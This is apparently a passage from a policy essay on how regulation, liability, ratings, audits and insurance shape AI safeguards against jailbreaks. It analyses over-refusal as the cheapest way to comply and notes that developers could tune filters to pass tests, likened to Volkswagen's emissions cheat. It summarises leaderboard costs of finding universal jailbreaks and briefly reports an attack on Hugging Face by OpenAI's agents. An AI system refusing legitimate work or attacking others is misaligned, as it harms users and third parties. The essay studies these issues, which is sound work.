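The order that took Fable 5 off the market in June relied on export controls, which weren't written with safeguards in mind. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in their use. It advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality, which would have let Anthropic comply without suspending access for everyone.

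The order had two weaknesses as a way to improve safeguards. It gave Anthropic no published target, and it left very little time, because each day without the model meant lost sales for Anthropic and lost access for its customers.

Under those conditions a developer will choose whatever it can finish soonest. Anthropic's quickest option was a classifier that also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. A better technique might have caught the targeted requests with fewer false alarms, but Anthropic had taken months to develop its earlier improvements. One case can't show how other developers would respond, but it fits the broader evidence that firms need time to invent.

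### How the Clean Air Act changed cars

The best-known technology-forcing rule is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. It required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% by 1976. No existing technology could achieve these cuts. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) stresses that the act set the standards without naming a device, so each company could look for its own solution.

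Honda and Chrysler redesigned their engines, while most other companies chose catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Ford and General Motors built different kinds of converter. The oil industry had to take the lead out of petrol because lead ruined the catalysts. By 1981 the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants, had become the favoured technology.

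The deadlines slipped badly. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Congress later granted longer delays, moving the 90% cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and the cut in carbon monoxide to 1981. It also relaxed the 1981 limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile, the level it had first demanded for 1976, to 1 gram.

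The rule still had a large effect. The EPA set weaker interim limits for 1975, and a report for the California Air Resources Board found that almost every carmaker installed converters to meet them, at significant cost. The standards kept tightening, and the nitrogen oxide limit fell by about 98% between 1975 and 2005, according to Johnson. Lee Iacocca and other car executives had warned that the original 90% cut "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

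Carmakers might have developed some of this technology anyway, but they had little commercial reason to, since a driver who pays for a cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) tested the effect of regulation using patents filed between 1970 and 1998. Higher spending on compliance was followed by more patents on emission control in 1970–73 and 1990–93, just after the two strictest laws, and the link was stronger in the earlier period. Patenting fell in the late 1970s, when Congress was postponing the deadlines. Suppliers also patented more, so the rule created work for companies it didn't regulate.

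These results depend on splitting the years into periods. The same researchers found no significant link between compliance spending and emission patents when they looked for a single relationship across all the years (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*). They attribute this to the 1980s, when no new limits came in. That explanation is plausible, and patents still peaked around the strict laws, but the lack of a significant link overall makes the statistics less decisive than the history of the converter itself. The patents also don't show whether the companies took researchers away from other useful work.

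### Why deadlines have to be believable

Airbags provide a comparison, because the same carmakers faced a similar rule at almost the same time. In 1970 the US safety regulator ordered them to fit automatic crash protection to front seats by July 1973. General Motors sold some cars with airbags in 1974, but both it and Ford dropped airbags later in the decade after poor sales and doubts about their safety. Airbags didn't become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

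Gerard and Lave argue that the difference came from how the government ran the two programmes, not from cost or technical difficulty. In earlier work they pointed out that the safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines, while carmakers who wanted a long delay from the EPA needed an act of Congress. Carmakers therefore had more reason to take the EPA seriously. Lee and colleagues think this account neglects how hard it was to turn early airbags into a reliable product. They also found that airbag patents rose with regulatory pressure, so the rule seems to have led to inventions long before most drivers could benefit from them.

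A simple calculation shows why belief matters. Suppose research would cost a company *R*, missing the deadline would cost it *F*, and it thinks the government will enforce the deadline with probability *e*. The research is worthwhile when

*eF* > *R*.

Suppose the penalty *F* is $10 million, the research cost *R* is $3 million and the chance of enforcement *e* is 90%. The company does the research, because the expected penalty of $9 million is more than the research cost. Now suppose that legislators double the standard's strictness, which raises *R* to $8 million, and the company thinks the rule has only a 50% chance of surviving. The expected penalty falls to $5 million, which is less than the research cost, so the company does nothing and lobbies for a delay. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, argues that when a pollution rule is too strict, firms can count on someone stepping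 in to relieve them of it.

Regulators therefore have to know roughly what firms could achieve, and the firms usually know this better than they do. The EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out what carmakers could achieve. According to Vinsel, this was harder because a legal settlement had barred carmakers since 1969 from sharing emissions research with one another.

### Scrubbers and research budgets

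Sulphur scrubbers clean the smoke from coal-fired power stations. From the 1970s, US standards in effect required many new plants to install them, which made the rule closer to a design requirement. Lee and colleagues review two studies of scrubbers, one by David Popp and one by Margaret Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell. Both used patents and other records to show that the requirement stimulated innovation and made scrubbers cheaper to run.

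Popp's study also supports the usual objection to design requirements. Before 1990, inventors reduced the cost of scrubbers without making them remove more sulphur, because a plant gained nothing by exceeding the required level. After 1990, power companies could trade permits to emit sulphur, and inventors also began to make scrubbers remove more of it. If a law prescribed a particular classifier for AI models, developers would likewise have a reason to run it on less computing power, but little reason to make it more accurate.

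Evidence from a wider range of industries is weaker. In a 1997 study of US manufacturing industries, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that research spending rose after the cost of complying with environmental rules went up, but they found little sign that the industries then produced more patents. Some of the money may have gone into adapting existing equipment, which takes a lot of engineering time but doesn't lead to a patent.

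Many firms did the same under the pollution laws of the 1970s. *Radical Technology-Forcing* reports that they met nearly all of the first standards by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe. A strict rule therefore does not guarantee invention if companies can comply with something they already have.

### When over-refusal is the cheapest way to comply

AI developers already have something like that in the filter's threshold. A rule that limits misses and ignores false positives would push them to lower the threshold.

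The filter described earlier catches 95 of 100 harmful requests a day and raises 5,000 false alarms. Suppose a law requires it to catch 97. The developer can comply at once by switching to a stricter setting that raises 15,000 false alarms, or it can spend $3 million on research to catch 97 with the original 5,000. If each additional false alarm costs the user $10 and the developer 50 cents in lost business, a year at the stricter setting costs users $36.5 million and the developer about $1.8 million. A developer that expects to replace the model within a year will therefore choose the stricter setting. If the law also capped false alarms at 5,000, the developer would have to do the research.

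Car engines had a similar trade-off. Burning fuel at a higher temperature destroys more hydrocarbons but produces more nitrogen oxides. Johnson writes that in the 1960s, when the rules targeted hydrocarbons, engineers often raised the temperature, which increased nitrogen oxides. Once the law limited both, adjusting the temperature was no longer enough, and carmakers needed devices that reduced one pollutant without increasing the other.

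None of the rules in the table limits false positives. Regulators may hesitate to add a cap because a company could then blame it for a missed attack. They would also have to decide which requests count as harmless. The hospital engineer's request for an exploit would be a hard case, since Anthropic itself classes it as high-risk dual use. A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by applying the cap only to requests that nearly everyone agrees are harmless, such as school biology and routine debugging, and could set separate caps for virologists and security engineers.

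### What carries over to AI

Jailbreaks are harder to regulate than car exhaust. Every car pollutes on every trip, so an inspector can run it on a fixed driving schedule and measure its emissions in grams per mile. Successful attacks using an AI model may be so rare that a regulator can learn very little from years without one about whether a safeguard works. A rule would have to use a substitute measure, such as the time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak.

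Suppose the law required a system to go through 40 hours of testing by a government team without the team finding a jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, a system that takes *m* hours on average to jailbreak passes a test of *T* hours with probability e^(−*T*/*m*). The table uses *T* = 40.

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.8% |
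| 40 hours | 37% |
| 400 hours | 90% |

Weak systems would reliably fail the test, but a developer that wanted to be fairly sure of passing would need to do about ten times better than the nominal standard. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed just over seven hours to break one of the best-protected systems, so the rule would have required developers to build better safeguards than existed then.

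Unlike an emissions test, a test of safeguards also has to account for attackers who adapt, so passing once would prove little. Testers would have to keep inventing attacks and repeat the test after each model's release, and the law would have to set a deadline for developers to fix the weaknesses found.

Companies can also design their safeguards to pass the test rather than to prevent harm. Volkswagen wrote software that applied its full pollution controls only when a car was being tested. A developer could do something similar without fraud by training its filter on the kinds of attack it expects the government to try. Keeping the test attacks secret would help, provided the testers have a reason to search thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments set targets and AI companies pay private regulators to check them. If those regulators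 are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust to how closely they are checked, and the regulators have little reason to devise better checks.

The evidence on timing applies better to AI. Lee and colleagues found that patents on emission controls rose until one to three years before new limits took effect, which suggests that companies invented in advance. AI developers release models every few months, so they might need a year's notice, while carmakers needed five. Eighteen days was enough for a patch, but a published schedule of rising standards, like the one for nitrogen oxides, would let developers begin research before each limit applies.

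### How a weak rule can lower safety

Requirements can also fail by landing on the wrong company. A hospital may buy software from a specialist firm that has adapted a large developer's model, and either company can add safeguards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a rule for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. The simplest version of their model has five premises:

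1. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level but not lower it.
2. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.
3. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and the two companies share it in proportions agreed beforehand.
4. The law sets a minimum for the final product, binds only the specialist, and is always enforced.
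5. Both companies maximise profit, and the developer can predict what the specialist will do.

Let β₀ be the safety the developer provides and β₁ the final level. If they share revenue equally, their profits are

developer: β₁/2 − β₀²

specialist: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)².

Without a law, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each company stops at 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

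Now suppose the law requires 0.49, slightly less than the product already had. The developer realises that if it adds nothing, the specialist will reach 0.49 on its own, because the law requires it and the specialist would still make a tiny profit. The developer then saves its entire cost and loses only half of the 0.01 fall in revenue.

| Minimum set by law | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
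|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to go on as before, so the law has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some minimum will make the product less safe.

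The last row shows that binding both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits. Each would have been willing to add more safety if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance. This may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The conclusion depends on some generous premises. This version assumes that customers pay for all the safety they get, so it leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for having a law. The researchers also simulated a version in which companies choose both safety and performance, and found backfiring there too. The first premise may be the least realistic for a frontier model, because a specialist can add a filter to its own product but can't easily change what the developer's model has learned. The EU and California put their main duties for such models on the developer, so this failure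 is more likely under laws that regulate only hospitals, banks or other users of AI.

### Liability after the harm

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm that no rule covered. If a criminal uses a model to attack the hospital, its patients might argue that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In the earlier example, a developer that refused to spend $7 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm would struggle to defend itself. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

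Liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer, which knows more about its model than a regulator does. But the developer learns what the court considers reasonable only after the harm, and it will expect to pay for only part of the damage. If victims can prove their case with probability *v*, the harm is *H* and the company can pay at most *K*, its expected share is

*s* = *v* × min(*H*, *K*)/*H*.

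Suppose victims have a 50% chance of winning and the company can pay at most $20 billion. Then *s* is 50% for an attack that does $1 billion of damage, 10% for $100 billion and 1% for $1 trillion. Relative to the damage, liability is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that safeguards on biology are meant to prevent.

Liability also covers mainly one kind of error. The patients could sue over an attack that the filter missed, but the engineer would rarely have grounds to sue over a model's refusal to answer her. A developer that fears lawsuits can protect itself by making its model refuse more, just as it can under a law that counts only misses.

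Evidence from medicine shows that liability can encourage or discourage innovation. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Patents on implants fell sharply compared with patents on other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics didn't change noticeably. The suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers because that small market wasn't worth the risk. AI developers are in a similar position when they supply models to specialist firms. If a few virology customers bring in little revenue but create a large risk of lawsuits, the easiest response is to block virology for everyone.

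In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), however, the same two economists found that US states that limited doctors' liability later had fewer medical device patents. Doctors who fear lawsuits probably buy more devices that make treatment safer, which gives inventors a reason to develop them. Liability may therefore encourage better safeguards when customers risk being sued and can buy something to reduce that risk. It may also drive suppliers away when a small sale exposes them to a large risk.

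### The case against mandates

One objection is that requirements favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, and 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. California's law reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which meets much of this objection. However, a small company could release a dangerous model too. A rule based on what the model can do would cover that case, and the government could pay for the tests. Some small firms would gain, as the suppliers of catalytic converters did, because developers that have to meet a standard will want to buy better filters.

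Critics also fear that the law will freeze today's methods. Performance requirements are supposed to prevent this, but Lee and colleagues note that a standard based on one prototype can in practice force everyone to use that prototype. The EU's Code poses a milder version of this risk. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance by other methods. A developer with a better technique may therefore stay with the process the Code describes, because its lawyers know the regulator will accept it. The Commission could reduce this pressure by publishing which alternatives it has accepted and why, which would give the next company to use one the same certainty.

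*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) models a race in which careless developers move faster. Punishing them can slow them down, but it can also reduce innovation through over-regulation, whereas rewarding careful developers can speed up progress without making it less safe. The comparison assumes that someone can tell which developers are careful and is willing to pay them. The reward also has to be larger than what a developer gains from skipping precautions, and for a company competing for tens of billions of dollars in revenue, that gain could be far larger than any existing prize.

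## Standards, audits and insurance

Governments and funders can reward careful developers only if they can tell who is careful, and the hospital needs to know this too when it chooses a model. Standards, which are written agreements on how to do or measure something, are meant to help. Unlike a law, a standard binds a developer only if a government, an insurer or a customer insists on it, but it can still lead to better safeguards.

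A standard can give everyone a common way to measure safeguards. When two developers test their filters on different attacks, outsiders cannot tell which filter is better.

A good result on a recognised test also gives buyers proof of quality. In the earlier example, a developer needed a reward of more than $2 million to make research on a better safeguard worthwhile. If passing the test won the developer 50 hospital contracts with a profit of $50,000 each, the total profit of $2.5 million would be enough.

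Developers can also share research costs through a standard, though each would rather let the others pay. A standards body could solve this free-rider problem by letting only contributors use its certification mark.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on capability gain (what it adds beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. It could also be used to set bounty payments.

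In the fuller draft that Anthropic published in July, reviewers add up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level afterwards, for example if no fix is possible soon, but they may not lower it, even if it is too high. This could lead developers to block more than they need to.

The Frontier Model Forum released its own version in November, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's. The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and describes what earns the lowest and highest scores. Here is how two invented findings would score.

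| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds new flaws in many kinds of software and, separately, writes malware, almost as well as with no safeguards | Finds one old flaw that every scanner detects |
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 (a novice can automate it) | 3 (a novice can automate it) |
| Ease of discovery | 0 (took costly computing and a privileged account) | 3 (anyone can look it up) |
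| Simple total | 9 | 6 |

B's simple total is two-thirds of A's, but under the Forum's rules the capability gain caps the final rating. B therefore gets the lowest rating, and its developer can handle it through ordinary security practice. A is urgent even though almost nobody knows about it. If someone posted the method online, A's discovery score would rise from 0 to 3 without any change in the model.

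Telling the two apart could spare users a hurried fix like Anthropic's stricter classifier in June. If officials and the company had already agreed that a finding like B could wait, engineers would have had time to look for a more precise fix. Officials and the company would still have had to agree on the facts, since officials might not accept a developer's word that other models can do the same thing.

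The moving baseline also means that one model with weak safeguards lowers the rating of jailbreaks on every equally capable model. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic, which adds little because attackers can already buy that service or use another model with fewer safeguards. The lower rating is correct as a measure of added harm, but two developers with weak safeguards could each cite the other's model as the reason their own jailbreaks are minor.

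Both documents cover only cyberattacks, so neither includes a way to rate a jailbreak about pathogens. The Forum's version also isn't final. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it.

### Where formal standards stand

In the European Union, regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring, and their work has run late. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard for such models exists.

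In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but it sets no error rates for filters. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards in June. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking what frontier models can do. The results may help officials, but a hospital can't use them to choose a model because they are classified.

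A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An assessor checks the company's processes, so a certified company could still have a poor filter. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on safeguards describes what its members do but sets no requirements.

None of these documents requires a developer to publish its false positives alongside its misses. The severity scales don't either, because they rate only attacks that succeeded. A developer could therefore fix every serious jailbreak on schedule and comply with all of them, even if the fixes made its model useless to security engineers.

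### Ratings that count one error or both

Independent testers have moved faster than the standards bodies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's automated toolkit combined known methods into several hundred thousand prompts and ran them against four models. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the domains tested, and $24 in cybersecurity alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

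These prices are based on an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert who could build on what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that some developer already defends against, so it encourages weaker developers to catch up but gives the leaders no reason to develop new defenses. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

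The leaderboard measures only resistance to attack. When FAR.AI published it, Fable 5 still had the wide safety margin that had diverted so many harmless requests. That margin may partly explain the model's good result, but readers can't tell from the leaderboard how much.

Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one. Scale AI ranks models by how readily they give harmful answers and shows the over-refusal score in brackets beside the rank. A buyer can see both kinds of error, but a developer can still improve its model's rank by making the model refuse more.

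Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis says that otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The table shows the effect for three invented models if refusals count double in a simple average.

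| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score on refusals alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 67 |
| Cautious | 98% | 70% | 98 | 89 |
| Precise | 94% | 95% | 94 | 94 |

Combining the errors reverses the order. But a model that answers nothing still gets 67 points, so a standard based on a simple average would also need a minimum score for each error.

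For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The hospital engineer's request for an exploit presumably falls outside it, so she couldn't tell from a high score whether the model would help her. The results for open-weight models also don't reflect any filters a company might add, because Artificial Analysis tests these models on its own machines, as an attacker would.

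### What crash tests did to car design

Cars offer a long record of what public ratings can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has crash-tested new cars and published ratings since 1995. In a 2011 study of its side-impact test, IIHS researchers Teoh and Lund found that drivers of vehicles rated "good" were about 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated "poor", after adjusting for differences such as driver age and vehicle weight. People who choose well-rated cars may also be more likely to wear seat belts, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

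That result shows that the test predicts deaths, but not that publishing the ratings made carmakers improve their designs, since cars were getting safer anyway. The best evidence that publication had this effect comes from a case in which carmakers designed for the test.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began driving cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. Many did badly, and carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. General progress in engineering would have improved both sides, so the gap suggests that the ratings caused much of the improvement on the driver's side. It also shows that several companies had strengthened only the side that the institute tested.

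The IIHS responded by rating the passenger side as well. It also makes its tests harder when most cars pass them. In 2021 it introduced a side-impact test with a heavier, faster barrier, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

If raters test biology questions in English, an AI developer could similarly strengthen its safeguards against those and neglect other languages. It could also neglect false positives if raters count only misses. Keeping tests secret helps with a narrower problem, training on the test itself. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This problem doesn't arise in the IIHS's crash tests, even though carmakers know exactly how they are run, because a car can't memorize answers.

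### Who audits, and against what

Ratings cover what an outsider can test, while an auditor can go inside the company and check, for instance, whether it monitors the accounts it promised to monitor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two new audit laws, said the state can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

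Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws on 9 September 2026. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits in California. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, a voluntary tier with higher standing. Newsom ordered officials on 18 September to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

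Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. An audit may make it easier for a developer to defend itself in court if its model causes harm, which gives it some reason to pay for one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define a covered audit as one of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The most relevant state law requires frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer had kept its promises even if those promises were weak. The audit would make the promises more believable, but it wouldn't show whether the developer's filter was any good unless the framework set a target for it.

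Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a bad audit has consequences only if the company, its customers or the public act on it.

#### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

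An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even a non-profit may need a company's help. To investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, adds that METR did the work with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR would have struggled to do the same work without OpenAI's cooperation, though this doesn't show that it softened its findings.

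AB 1405 has rules against conflicts of interest. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of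 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

California could do the same by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Checking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney. A second team might fail to break the same filter because its members were less skilled, so the state would need several teams and a record of how often each one finds what the others missed.

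### How an insurer could price a safeguard

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than most auditors to care whether a safeguard works. Suppose a developer buys cover for claims of up to $100 million, and the insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a claim that reaches the limit. The expected payment is $2 million a year, and with 30% added for expenses and profit the premium is $2.6 million. If tests convince the insurer that a better filter halves the chance, the premium falls to $1.3 million, which saves the developer $1.3 million a year whether or not an attack happens.

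The general formula for the saving is

(1 + *k*) × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*L*, *K*),

where *k* is the insurer's margin, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of a claim before and after the improvement, *L* is the loss and *K* is the limit of the policy. If the attack would do $1 billion of damage, the limit is still $100 million, so the discount reflects only a tenth of the harm. Insurance therefore turns part of a future liability into a yearly bill, but it doesn't make the developer pay for harm that no court would have charged to it.

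Car insurers can estimate *p*₀ from millions of accidents. Nobody has such records for biological attacks with AI, so an insurer would have to rely on a substitute, such as FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak, and guess how it relates to real attacks. The insurer would also pay nothing when a filter blocks the hospital engineer's request, so it would reward a stricter setting. An insurer that also sold the hospital a guarantee against excessive refusals would have to weigh those refusals against the risk of an attack.

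Insurers already sell similar guarantees. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025, Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI mistakes, such as a chatbot's false statements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance for the companies that pass. These products mainly protect businesses from faulty AI, which is a different risk from someone using a frontier model to attack others.

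Cover for wider harm is becoming harder to get in ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the sum much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

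### Slow standards and the companies that write them

Critics point out that AI changes faster than committees can write standards. The Forum's framework appeared about four months after Anthropic's proposal, and by then Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with a newer version. Delay matters less when a standard sets a required result, such as how hard a jailbreak must be to find, provided testers keep updating their attacks. The IIHS has kept its ratings useful for three decades this way, though cars change more slowly than AI models.

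A more serious objection is that the largest companies write the rules. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the severity scale as part of a bid by Anthropic to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market would count as minor on its scale. But Techzine also judged that bypass minor, and the companies that write safeguards know more than anyone else about how those safeguards fail. It makes sense to let them draft the method and have others decide what counts as passing.

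According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws, arguing that a state system would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. A developer that had to pass 50 different state audits would waste a lot of money, and small developers would suffer most. California reduces this risk by having auditors refer to existing ISO and NIST standards in their procedures. But as long as those standards omit false positives, auditors who follow them will have no reason to count the engineer's refused request.
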